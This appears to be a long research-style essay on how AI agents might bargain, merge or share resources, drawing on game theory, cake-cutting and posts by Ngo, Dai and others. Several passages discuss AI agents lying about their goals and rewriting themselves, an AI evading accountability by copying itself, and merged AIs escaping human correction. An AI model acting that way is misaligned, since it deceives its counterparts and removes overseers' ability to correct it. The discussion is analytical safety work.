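Indivisible stakes are easier to deal with. Fearon argued that states can usually compensate for them with payments, concessions on other issues, turn-taking or lotteries, and noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell showed that a lottery leaves only the problem of making the loser accept the result. A successor can also solve that problem.

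Slepnev's claim therefore holds up well against commitment problems and less well against private information. Neither explains the two demands for 60%, because the founders know each other's strength and make commitments too easily. They lack a way to choose the same deal. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) treat this as a general problem for AI agents. Each agent may act on an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and their combined behaviour may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

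### False goals and altered goals

The Nash solution also assumes that the founders know each other's utility functions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a founder could lie about its goals and then make the lie true. In his example, an agent demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. If the agent then rebuilds itself so that it really does get angry, secure joint construction will prove that it has the goals it claimed.

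War is worth 0.3 to each founder, and the Nash solution splits the resource evenly, giving each 0.5. Suppose the first founder alters itself to enjoy fighting anyone who refuses its terms, so that war is now worth 0.6 to it. Avoiding war then gains the two founders only 0.1 in total, and the Nash solution gives the first founder 0.65 and the other 0.35. The first founder is better off by its original goals too. But if both founders alter themselves this way, each wants at least 0.6 and they go to war. By their original goals, each then gets 0.3, just as if both had locked in demands for 60%.

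A founder can also gain by hiding an aversion to risk. Suppose war would leave both founders with nothing. The first founder's utility is the square root of its share, x, and the second's utility equals its share, 1 − x. The Nash solution maximises √x(1 − x), which gives the first founder a third of the resource. If it pretends that its utility also equals its share, it gets half. This lie may be harder to detect because it does not involve a strange new goal.

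Dai replied that the founders should agree on a way to find out each other's real utility functions, perhaps from records of how each was trained. The deal should not depend on the goals a founder reports, or even on the goals it verifiably has now. Dai thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at another's original goals from its historical knowledge and from simulations.

Ngo doubted this, because an agent trying to hide its goals can put as much intelligence into the task as an equally intelligent agent puts into uncovering them. The first agent's behaviour from before it became so capable may not help, because a sincere change of goals is hard to distinguish from growing skill at hiding bad ones. He added that founders who could see each other's real goals would not need secure joint construction to prove them. Another participant suggested that AIs might develop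 a way to reveal their inner workings to each other under agreed conditions, so that skill at deception would no longer matter.

Even knowing the original goals would not be enough. Once the first founder has altered itself, it really will fight if it gets only half, so the second founder does better to give it 0.65 and keep 0.35 than to insist on the original goals and get 0.3 from war. Dai's rule removes the incentive to alter one's goals only if the founders commit to it before anyone does so.

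### Conditional commitments and different ideas of fairness

Founders that can read each other's programs may still clash because, under the folk theorems, conditional commitments can support a 60–40 split as well as an even one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both sides get nothing.

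Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot but yields to any program that can never yield. The best reply is a program that can never yield. If both sides reason like this, they both submit such programs and don't meet, even though each program could read the other.

One response is to accept a deal one considers unfair, but only on terms that do not reward the other side for its demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose two agents get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the fair split is 11 for the first and 13 for itself. If the first agent accepted that split, others would learn to claim similar ideas of fairness. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because the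 other then gets less than the 12 that the first agent considers fair.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler version, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If two founders each believe they deserve 60%, both get 40% and the remaining 20% is wasted. This is better than war, and a founder that raised its claim to 70% would still get 40%.

But the higher claim would reduce the other founder's payoff to 0.3 without reducing the claimant's own, so founders could make such claims as threats or out of spite. Under Yudkowsky's version, a founder that claims more also loses something. Neither version defines a fair division. Yudkowsky assumed that each agent had an answer.

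### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni and colleagues study renegotiation programs, which are designed to repair a clash. Each contains an ordinary program as its default and first works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, both programs could propose the third slot whenever their defaults pick different slots.

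The paper proves that each player would do at least as well with some renegotiation program as with any other program, provided the player is certain that the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This holds even if the players' other beliefs about each other are wrong.

Players could still disagree about which improvement to propose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each program output a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each player has no reason to avoid programs that guarantee it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each side.

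In the 60% example, each founder's guarantee is 0.4 if the peaceful outcomes in the table are the only ones available. The founders could both get 0.4 by destroying a fifth of the resource and splitting the rest equally. Offering this fallback is safe because the other founder gets no more from it than from conceding.

The guarantee can be weak. If each founder could demand any share up to the whole resource, the lowest Pareto-optimal payoff would be 0, which is worse than war. The guarantee would then matter only for conflicts so destructive that total surrender would be better. The researchers also proved that the guarantee cannot be improved in general, because players may hold beliefs that lead them to an outcome no better than the one it guarantees.

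In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one founder of a joint successor demands a 50% share of the successor's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if these demands clash, both try to take over without using the device, so they still fight but the outcome is less terrible.

A milder fallback can make founders bargain harder. In the 60% example, if a clash leads to a fallback worth 0.4 to each founder, locking in a demand is never worse than waiting and is sometimes better. If both founders always lock in, each gets 0.4, which is less than the 0.45 each expected when a clash meant war and they locked in half the time. The Center therefore considers a condition it calls participation independence, which requires a founder to make the same demands as if the other founder had not agreed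 to renegotiate.

It also considers a stricter condition, under which the demands must be the same as if the founder had known in advance that the other would not take part. A founder that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% had it known this, meets the first condition and fails the stricter one. Researchers have not settled which condition founders need.

The proofs also assume that the players choose their programs independently, and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program. The Center thinks the version with sets of outcomes needs reworking, because it offers its fallback even to opponents that renegotiate more aggressively.

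### Safe Pareto improvements

Renegotiation is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The parties can adopt one without agreeing on what is fair or predicting who would have won.

In a simulated war, founders bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. This avoids the damage of a real war, though the simulation would need accurate information about any weapons the founders are hiding. The Center mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

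Surrogate goals protect an agent against threats. The agent builds a successor that also cares about something the agent itself does not value, and that gives in to threats against this new goal as readily as to threats against the original ones. An opponent then loses no bargaining power by threatening the surrogate goal instead, and carrying out that threat does not harm what the agent originally wanted. Ngo's angry agent changes its goals to get a better deal, whereas this agent tries to keep the deal the same and suffer less harm if bargaining fails.

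Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work with token games. The players choose between symbolic moves, having committed themselves in advance to what they will do for each combination. In one example, the original game is a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, a move it would never choose by itself. The token game uses this move, together with payments between the players, to improve the results:

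| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, the second concedes in the real one. This gives the players 8 and 0, and the first then pays 3 to the second. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This only changes the scale, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should play the same way. Neither ever does worse than before, and both lose much less in a clash.

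The paper gives exact conditions for such improvements to exist when the players can pay each other and, for two players, when they can destroy some of their own payoffs. It also tests the methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Payments made improvements much more common and larger, but they also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, which may create a new bargaining problem. Oesterheld has also noted that an improvement on the players' default strategies need not be better than some third strategy that a player could adopt instead.

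*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to an outsider who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game is better for both players without predicting how they will play either game.

Under the paper's conditions, neither payments nor destroying payoffs can produce a token game that improves on the 60% example. All three peaceful outcomes already divide the whole resource, so making one better for one founder would make it worse for the other. Improving only the result of a clash would change the founders' reasons for locking in a demand.

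Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this obstacle by bringing in an outside bettor. The founders play the 60% game with tokens and promise not to fight, whatever the result. If both tokens stand for a 60% demand, each founder keeps 0.3 and the bettor gets the remaining 0.4, but otherwise the bettor gets nothing. A bettor who thinks this outcome has a 25% chance would pay up to 0.1 for the deal, and the founders would split the price equally.

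The founders lose as much from a clash as before, so they have no new reason to demand more. If each makes the higher demand half the time, as in the equilibrium described earlier, each now expects 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, and together they expect the full value of the resource. The scheme works only if the bettor cannot influence the game and the founders do not revise their beliefs about each other when they see the price. It also requires somebody outside the game who can receive part of the resource, and two founders that control everything between them would have nobody to bet with.

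## Sharing cakes without a single arbiter

Most of the deals described so far put one machine in charge of everything. In 2025 Ngo argued that founders may do better if each keeps some power and they agree on a procedure for deciding together. He calls this coalitional agency, because the joint agent remains a coalition of parts with their own goals.

In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob value cake linearly, so the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. A successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to Alice if her weight is higher and all of it to Bob if his is. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between ways of dividing the cake, as on the flat frontier of the paperclip case, and the smallest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. If a coin toss decided who got the cake, the loser would again have a reason to back out.

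Ngo sees a deeper problem than this one. Once Alice and Bob merge, nothing in the successor protects their separate interests. They may want it to be fair to both, but a weighted sum can't include that extra value. They could write a complete policy in advance if they could foresee every situation, but real founders can't. Real founders also have to ask each other what they want, which gives both a chance to lie.

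Ngo therefore suggests that founders bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully and following the rules. Simple candidates include putting each party in sole charge of one kind of decision, drawing lots for who decides each question, voting between two options, and letting one party choose a delegate. Each gives the parties a kind of control that extends to unforeseen problems. The founders could in principle use Nash's solution to select the procedure, though Ngo knows of little work on this.

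Some of these candidates suit large groups better than pairs. A vote between two equal founders is tied whenever they disagree, and if each founder takes charge of some decisions, their choices may clash.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also sketches a more elaborate coalition, which uses a different mechanism for beliefs, plans and values.

Ngo proposes a prediction market for beliefs. If a share pays $1 when a cake is red, Alice, who is 90% sure it is red, will buy shares at $0.50, and Bob, who is 90% sure it is green, will sell them. If the cake is red, Alice gains money and therefore more influence on later prices. Traders also have a reason to correct inconsistencies. If a share in "red" and a share in "not red" together cost $1.10, anyone can sell both and make ten cents for certain. In Critch and Russell's result, weight moves to the founder who predicted better, and Ngo takes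 this as a sign that bargaining founders would arrive at something like a market. But with only two traders, each can move the price by pretending to be less eager to trade than they are.

Markets work less well for plans, because a person can profit from predicting any one part of a complicated plan but must control every part to make it happen. If the coalition adopts the plan with the highest claimed value, its members will exaggerate. Ngo prefers an auction, in which members bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns. This discourages exaggeration, because a member that expects a reward of 6 would expect to lose 4 if it won with a bid of 10. One reader objected that a member might still overbid to mislead the others and profit later.

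Values need a third mechanism, because no observation settles which values are right, so a market in them could never pay out. Ngo suggests a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the paperclip and staple founders each had half the votes, they would get their fair coin flip. Founders with square-root utilities would both switch their votes to an even split. However, a voter can exploit this method by starting from an extreme position and demanding concessions for giving it up.

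Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often settle on something like this combination. He calls the work vague and tentative and has not proved the conjecture.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) developed part of the mathematics in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe each member of a coalition by a probability distribution that gives higher probabilities to the outcomes the member prefers. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the coalition's distribution than under its own.

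They proved that linear pooling never helps one member without hurting another. It works like a random dictatorship, in which a member with very different preferences may get to decide. Geometric pooling can help every member, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose Alice gives a compromise city 70%, Atlanta 29.9% and Boston 0.1%, while Bob gives the compromise 70% and swaps the other two figures. With equal influence, the geometric pool gives the compromise about 95% and each of the other cities about 2.4%. This raises both Alice's and Bob's expected utility from −0.62 to −0.53, whereas the linear pool would lower it to −1.47.

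This result is less useful to founders than it sounds. Alice gains only because, on her own, she would have gone to Atlanta 30% of the time even though she prefers the compromise. An expected utility maximiser would choose the compromise every time and could not gain by pooling. The model also leaves out lying, one of Ngo's main reasons for wanting a coalition.

### I cut, you choose

Ngo's best-known example of an incentive-compatible procedure is the old method of sharing a cake, in which one person cuts it in two and the other picks a piece. A cutter who makes two pieces it values equally gets half by its own valuation, whatever the chooser does, and a chooser who takes the piece it values more gets at least half by its own. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar rule for seabed mining. An applicant must propose two areas of equal estimated value, and an international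 authority reserves one for itself or for developing countries.

Suppose the left half of a cake is chocolate and the right half vanilla. Alice values all the chocolate at 9 and all the vanilla at 1, while Bob values them at 6 and 4. Half of a flavour is worth half as much as all of it.

A successor with equal weights gives the chocolate to Alice and the vanilla to Bob, so they get 9 and 4. The same happens at any weight on Alice between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4 Bob gets the whole cake, and above 0.8 Alice does.

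Suppose Alice cuts the cake honestly. The left piece contains 5/9 of the chocolate, and the right piece contains the other 4/9 and all the vanilla, so each is worth 5 to her. Bob values the left piece at 6 × 5/9 = 3.33 and the right one at 6 × 4/9 + 4 = 6.67, so he takes the right one. If Alice knows Bob's values, she can do better by putting 5/6 of the chocolate in the left piece. Bob then values both pieces at 5. If she adds a crumb to the right piece, he takes that piece and leaves her 9 × 5/6 = 7.5.

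| Division | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor with equal weights | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Alice cuts honestly | 5 | 6.67 | 11.67 |
| Alice cuts, knowing Bob's values | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Half of each flavour for each | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The procedure yields a total 1.33 lower than the successor does if Alice is honest, and 0.5 lower if she is not. But the total matters only if a util for Alice counts as much as a util for Bob. Both cuts are Pareto efficient because Bob has all the vanilla and Alice has only chocolate, so neither can gain unless the other loses. Bob would also have no reason to accept 4 from the successor when he can secure 5 as the chooser.

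The procedure is wasteful if the two flavours are swirled evenly together. Any piece that Alice considers half the cake is also half to Bob, so each gets 5. With separate flavours, Alice could have had 7.5 without Bob getting any less.

The founders also have to decide who cuts. Alice gets 5 if she cuts honestly, but 7.5 if Bob cuts honestly and she chooses. If neither knows the other's values, each would therefore rather choose than cut, but a cutter that knows the chooser's values has the advantage. If both are honest and a fair coin decides who cuts, Alice expects 6.25 and Bob 5.83.

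Cut-and-choose doesn't help the paperclip and staple founders, because the chooser takes the larger piece of the universe and the cutter never gets the 60% it needs. They would have to toss a coin for the right to choose, and the loser would still have to offer the winner a large enough piece. The procedure also wouldn't suit founders of unequal strength, because a founder that expected to win most of the universe in a war wouldn't settle for half.

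### How far the procedure rewards honesty

Bu, Song and Tao (2021) point out in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that the chooser never gains by acting against its true preferences, because it cannot influence the cut. The cutter can gain, as Alice does when she knows Bob's values, so by the strict definition cut-and-choose is not incentive-compatible. If Alice knows nothing about Bob, an uneven cut is risky, because she is left with 2.5 if he takes the piece with 5/6 of the chocolate. A cautious cutter who knows nothing about the chooser therefore cuts honestly, but founders who have studied each other before making a deal will rarely know so little.

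A cleverer procedure would not solve the problem completely. Bu and colleagues proved that if a procedure asks each party for its values and then divides the cake without using chance, it cannot both make honesty the best policy and guarantee each party half by its own valuation, even with only two parties. If the result must also be Pareto-optimal, a procedure that makes honesty the best policy cannot guarantee each party any fixed fraction of that half, however small.

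If everybody can see where each flavour begins and ends, the founders can get round the first result by each taking half of each flavour. Nobody can gain by lying, because the division doesn't depend on what they report, but they get only 5 each. Some procedures that use chance also reward honesty on average.

A weighted sum can do much worse when a founder lies. Suppose the successor weights the founders equally but must ask each for its values, which have to add up to 10. If Bob claims to value chocolate at 9.1 and vanilla at 0.9, the successor gives him the chocolate and Alice the vanilla. Bob gets 6 instead of 4, Alice gets 1 instead of 9, and the total falls from 13 to 7. In cut-and-choose, Bob can still get at least half of the cake's value to him, however Alice cuts it. This guarantee is a better reason to use cut-and-choose than its effect on honesty.

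A laboratory experiment reported in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018) supports that view. In it, 131 people divided cakes with computer opponents that always acted honestly. The participants manipulated each procedure at least half the time, and they were less truthful when they knew more about their opponents' values. Yet when they cut and the computer chose, they envied its piece in only 7% of cases. With procedures for three or four parties that guarantee a fair share but not freedom from envy, they envied another party in more than half of cases.

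About 80% of the participants also tried manipulations that could only hurt them, such as moving the cut in the wrong direction after seeing which piece the opponent took. AIs would presumably make fewer such mistakes. Because the computers were always honest, the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides try to deceive each other.

### Learning from repeated cuts

Founders may have to divide the same kind of resource repeatedly, such as each week's computing time. The cutter can then learn the chooser's values. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) showed that if the chooser always takes the piece it prefers, the cutter can use a binary search to find the cut that makes both pieces equally valuable to the chooser.

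Suppose Alice knows only that Bob prefers chocolate, so his midpoint lies somewhere in the chocolate half. Her honest cut puts 56% of the chocolate on the left, and he takes the right piece. With the next cake, she tries 78%, halfway between 56% and 100%. Bob again takes the right piece, and she gets 7. She then tries 89%, but he takes the left piece, which leaves her with 2. Her next cut, at 83%, is almost exactly at his midpoint, and from then on she can get about 7.5 from every cake.

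Bob can resist by choosing unpredictably, which hides his values but sometimes costs him the better piece. Brânzei and colleagues proved that each player has a strategy that gives it about half on average in the long run and holds the other to about half. Alice and Bob would then get about 5 each. This protects Bob from exploitation, but both would do better with an agreed division, which could give them 6.25 and 5.83.

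A more complicated resource is harder to exploit. If Alice likes the ends of a cake and Bob likes the middle, she can make two cuts, offer him the middle and keep both ends, but she has more to learn about his values. Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, measured the cutter's total loss over T cakes from not knowing an honest chooser's values at the start. With one cut per cake, the loss grows no faster than log T. With two or more cuts, it grows roughly as √T. If the cutter may divide the cake in any way, the loss grows at least as fast as T/(log T)², which is almost proportional to the number of cakes.

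### Would founders accept waste?

One reader replied to Ngo that truly linear founders wouldn't mind an all-or-nothing result. Suppose their resources can make 100 cakes for one founder or 90 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who could get 100. If they split the resources evenly, each expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 45 = 47.5 cakes. If all the resources go to the founder who could get 100, each expects 50. Before they know which of them that is, both therefore prefer a successor with equal weights, as in the survey of metals.

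Ngo accepted this for ideal founders but said that the deal fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Each founder has a reason to misstate its costs, and a founder that learns it will get no cake has a reason to break the deal. Outsiders can also interfere. If an ally of Alice offers the pair cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them, the successor might spend Bob's share of the resources on feeding Alice.

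Slepnev objected that founders should never accept a plan off the Pareto frontier. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each partner makes some decisions alone, and they can't always consult each other first, their choices will sometimes conflict. They could avoid this if one partner made every decision and fully considered the other's interests. But few people would give a partner that much power, because nothing would ensure that the partner kept considering their interests. Countries likewise put up with the waste of democratic competition because they don't trust anyone to rule without it.

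Slepnev and Ngo disagree mainly about what founders can build. Slepnev pictures a new machine that belongs to neither founder and whose goal both have checked. Ngo considers only joint agents that founders can assemble from existing agents. In that case, the ideal plan may require one founder to rule the other. If the founders can't build a trustworthy successor, the ideal plan is unavailable, and they can only look for the best remaining plan. Slepnev's argument still applies to the remaining plans, so the founders should not accept more waste than their lack of trust makes necessary.

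Another reader asked why the joint agent needs separate parts, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would wish. Ngo compared this to explaining the economy without companies. In principle, separate contracts between individuals could do everything a company does, but one set of company rules is easier to understand than hundreds of contracts.

### Other alternatives to a merger

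Founders that don't want to merge have several other options. The table compares them by how each would divide the chocolate and vanilla cake, whom the founders would have to trust, and how each would handle cases nobody foresaw.

| Arrangement | Alice and Bob get | Whom they must trust | Unforeseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger with equal weights | 9 and 4 | The successor | The successor applies its fixed goal |
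| Cut-and-choose | Between 5 and 6.67, and 7.5 and 5 | Each other, to respect the choice | They cut again, if they can divide what is at stake |
| Dividing and parting | 5 and 5 | Each other, not to attack later | Each founder decides for itself |
| Continued trade | Between 5 and 6.67, and 7.5 and 5 | Each other, to keep promises | They make a new bargain |
| Neutral third party | 6.25 and 5.83, if both are honest | The third party | The third party decides |
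| Random ruler after negotiation | 6.25 and 5.83, if they use Nash's solution | Whoever supervises the talks and the draw | The ruler decides, within any agreed limits |

The simplest option is for the founders to divide everything equally and separate. Neither has to reveal its values or check a complicated program, but both keep the means to attack. Separating is also useless to the paperclip and staple founders, and it wastes resources whenever the founders value different things.

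Trade can remove that waste. Suppose Alice and Bob start with half of each flavour. Alice's vanilla is worth 0.5 to her and 2 to Bob, so she can swap it for some of his chocolate. Both gain if she gets more than 5.6% but less than 33.3% of the cake's chocolate in return. At those two limits, the results match those of her two ways of cutting the cake. A simple swap reaches the Pareto frontier, ignoring the time and effort that bargaining takes. It also needs little trust if both hand over what they are trading at the same time, whereas longer deals need enforcement.

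A neutral third party can help them choose a point within the range. In 2006 Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler proposed the surplus procedure, in which each party privately tells a referee where it would cut the cake to make two pieces it values equally. Alice names the point with 56% of the chocolate to its left, and Bob names the one with 83%. The referee gives Alice everything to the left of her point and Bob everything to the right of his, which is worth 5 to each. The referee then splits the strip of chocolate between the points so that both get the same proportion of its value to them. Each gets half the strip, which brings Alice to 6.25 and Bob to 5.83.

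If Alice knows Bob's point, she can name one just to the left of it and get almost 7.5, so the referee doesn't remove the incentive to lie. The referee must also be honest and strong enough to enforce the result, and two founders that control nearly everything may not find one like that.

The last option is the lottery Dai proposed in 2010, in which the founders' AIs negotiate until a supervisor picks one of them at random to take over. The supervisor also keeps them from fighting and helps enforce any agreements they make. Without an agreement, Alice and Bob each expect half the value of the cake, or 5. If they use Nash's solution to improve on this, Alice gets about 69% of the chocolate, Bob gets everything else, and it no longer matters which AI the supervisor picks.

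One of Dai's readers objected that powerful people would never accept equal odds. Dai replied that the lottery could use other odds, since how much power each party should have is largely a separate question. Another reader pointed out that people could exaggerate what they want when programming their AIs. Someone who wanted 6 units of a good could build an AI that wanted 12 and have it give up the extra 6 in exchange for something else.

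Dai also suggested protecting against threats by having each AI treat any outcome worse than the lottery as just as bad as the lottery. Threatening such an AI with disaster would achieve nothing. But if the AI could hope for nothing better than the lottery, it would have no reason of its own to prevent a disaster.

One of Ngo's critics argued that coalitions are unstable because their members may pick a leader at random, turning the coalition into an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier, which is true for Alice and Bob's cake but not for the paperclip and staple founders. He added that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. Another reader doubted that this would last, since dictatorships may catch up once AI can do most of the work they now need their people to do.

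## AI systems whose goals are not written down

Most of the cases so far give each founder a utility function that both founders can read, so they can add the two together. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody wrote a utility function into them, and nobody can reliably find one by inspecting the numbers. One reader of Dai's 2019 post on coordination between AIs objected that even an AI that behaved like an expected utility maximiser might have its goals encoded somewhere in a network, in a form that is hard to extract.

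### Combining two networks

Dai replied that the founders could build a successor without turning their goals into formulas. They could isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, and the successor would maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He added that they would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights.

Suppose one founder's network scores plan X at 0.9 and plan Y at 0.1, while the other's scores them at 40 and 50. A successor that averages the raw scores prefers Y, by 25.05 to 20.45. If the founders first divide the second network's scores by 100, the successor prefers X, by 0.65 to 0.30. Founders who don't know what the scores mean cannot tell which successor carries out their deal.

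The part of an AI that evaluates outcomes may also be so entangled with the rest of its network that nobody can separate it. Dai answered that some AIs would have separable goals and be nearly as intelligent, and that these would outcompete the others because they could merge. This assumes that the benefits of merging outweigh any disadvantages of the separable design. Ngo's first reaction to a similar argument was that AIs with explicit utility functions would not be competitive, just as AI programs built from hand-written rules could not keep up with neural networks.

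In his other reply, Dai suggested that two AIs could negotiate over what a successor should value and build one with compromise values, which doesn't require utility functions. The nearest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children. When another reader took up the comparison, Dai pointed out that parents hand over their resources as late as possible, while the founding AIs would do so as soon as they could.

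This reply makes the merger easier to describe but harder to check. With secure joint construction, both founders can verify which network the new machine runs, but if neither can read the network, they still don't know what the machine will do with their resources. Ngo therefore thinks the procedure solves the problem only when the program contains an explicit utility function.

Founders might instead be able to work out a network's utility function from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found some support for this in language models asked to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A fitted utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

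*Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that a good fit to a fixed set of choices doesn't show that a model's values extend coherently to new cases. It tests this with ladders, series of statements that vary one feature by degrees, such as "a mild illness", "a serious illness" and "a fatal illness". The model compares each step of a ladder with the same 30 other statements. If its preferences are coherent, the share of comparisons a statement wins should rise or fall steadily along the ladder. Results from 100 ladders cast doubt on the earlier claim. Reasoning before answering seemed to matter more for coherence than model size.

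Founders have particular reason to worry about new cases, because a successor would search for the highest-scoring plans, and many of those would be unlike any of the choices used to fit the function.

### Readable goals and the pressure to simplify

In 2025 Ngo argued that merging depends more on whether an agent's goals are legible (readable and understandable to others) than on whether the agent maximises expected utility. A neural network might maximise a utility function that nobody can find, and an agent with a simple, readable goal might not be an expected utility maximiser. For example, the geometric rule for the couple choosing a city takes one sentence to state but violates the independence axiom.

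Ngo gives examples from business and history. Companies come close to having the explicit goal of making money for their shareholders, which helps them raise funds and buy one another. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because each country's interests had been reduced to the much simpler interests of its rulers. That made the deal easier to reach, but many of the people it affected had no say in it.

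Dai worries that if expected utility maximisers can merge easily, other agents will be tempted to become maximisers too, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. These agents, possibly including humans and AIs that share human values, would probably make the change before they understood what their utility functions should be. Dai has also suggested that AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, have an advantage in negotiating mergers.

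Ngo gave a political version of the problem, in which a small council will decide how advanced AI develops. A dictatorship can join in exchange for a seat for its dictator. A democracy would find this harder, because its citizens may not want their current leader to hold so much power.

Ngo was still fairly optimistic. The universe is big enough for many deals that benefit everyone. Few agents want their goals simplified, which gives them a shared reason to limit this kind of competition. He also imagined a "generational contract", under which powerful agents keep spending some of their resources on the values of their weaker ancestors, so each generation has less reason to fight the next.

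One reader was unpersuaded by the argument from the size of the universe. They pointed out that some agents value each additional part of it as much as the last, so having more to divide doesn't make them more generous. Limiting competition is also a coordination problem, since an agent that simplifies its goals while others hold back may gain the most.

The same reader offered what may be a better reason for optimism. An AI that serves humans could be instructed to keep them alive and give the resources back to them later. This instruction is short, but it refers indirectly to everything humans want, so humans would not have to simplify their values to compete. The founders would still need to know that the successor understood the instruction as they did.

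### Would merged AIs need laws?

Many people hope that laws will protect humans from AIs with different values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares the problem to choosing a country to live in. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a place with useful goods, work and little crime, and pay little attention to surveys of the inhabitants' values. Likewise, if robots trade for what they want, humans need not care much about the robots' values.

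Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be more like people choosing a country to retire in. With few skills to sell, they will depend on the robots to respect their property. Hanson argued that humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves. In a later essay, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who differ. The parties only need to be similar enough to use these methods.

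Dai replied to the 2009 essay in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Separate AIs might uphold property law because each needs it for protection against the others. Merged AIs have no disputes with one another, so they lose this reason to uphold the law. Dai concluded that preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect humans if AIs could merge easily.

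*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (lecture abstract, University of Oxford, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion, though it does not mention mergers. It argues that law is useful to humans partly because they have limited memories, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limitations have less reason to value law.

Hanson finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system, according to a forum discussion of *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*. He has also argued that agents can coordinate badly even when their values match perfectly. In a simple example, two agents with a common utility function each choose 0 when both would prefer 1. Dai answered that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values. He also expects AI designers to explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did, and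 to find some that coordinate far better than humans. He accepted that designers might sacrifice this ability for something else.

Other readers gave reasons why AIs might coordinate less well than Dai expects. An AI that breaks a promise might hide by copying itself to another computer, which is harder for humans because they have bodies. AIs may also differ from one another more than humans do, and so find one another harder to predict.

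Even if AIs never merge, their laws may not protect humans. One reader gave the example of the European empires, which kept fighting one another but still divided up much of Africa. A Native American nation that relied on the rules European states applied among themselves would have made a disastrous mistake. Hanson's argument therefore requires both that AIs use law and that they would lose a lot by writing a law that protects their own property but not human property.

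Dai still considers coordination between AIs a danger. His list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) includes the risk that such coordination will lead to larger economies of scale and concentrate resources and power.

### AIs that humans can correct

The 2019 post also raises a problem for AI safety. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Dai means a version in which humans also have this control over any successor the AI builds. It seemed to him that such an AI could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way. If so, and if merging brings a large advantage, corrigible AIs will fall behind. A safety method that aims to keep AIs competitive must therefore also preserve their ability to coordinate.

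Suppose the paperclip AI has an owner who can correct it, but nobody can correct the staple AI. If the owner keeps control of the successor, the staple AI could lose everything after the merger. If the owner gives up control, the paperclip AI will have helped build a successor that no human can correct.

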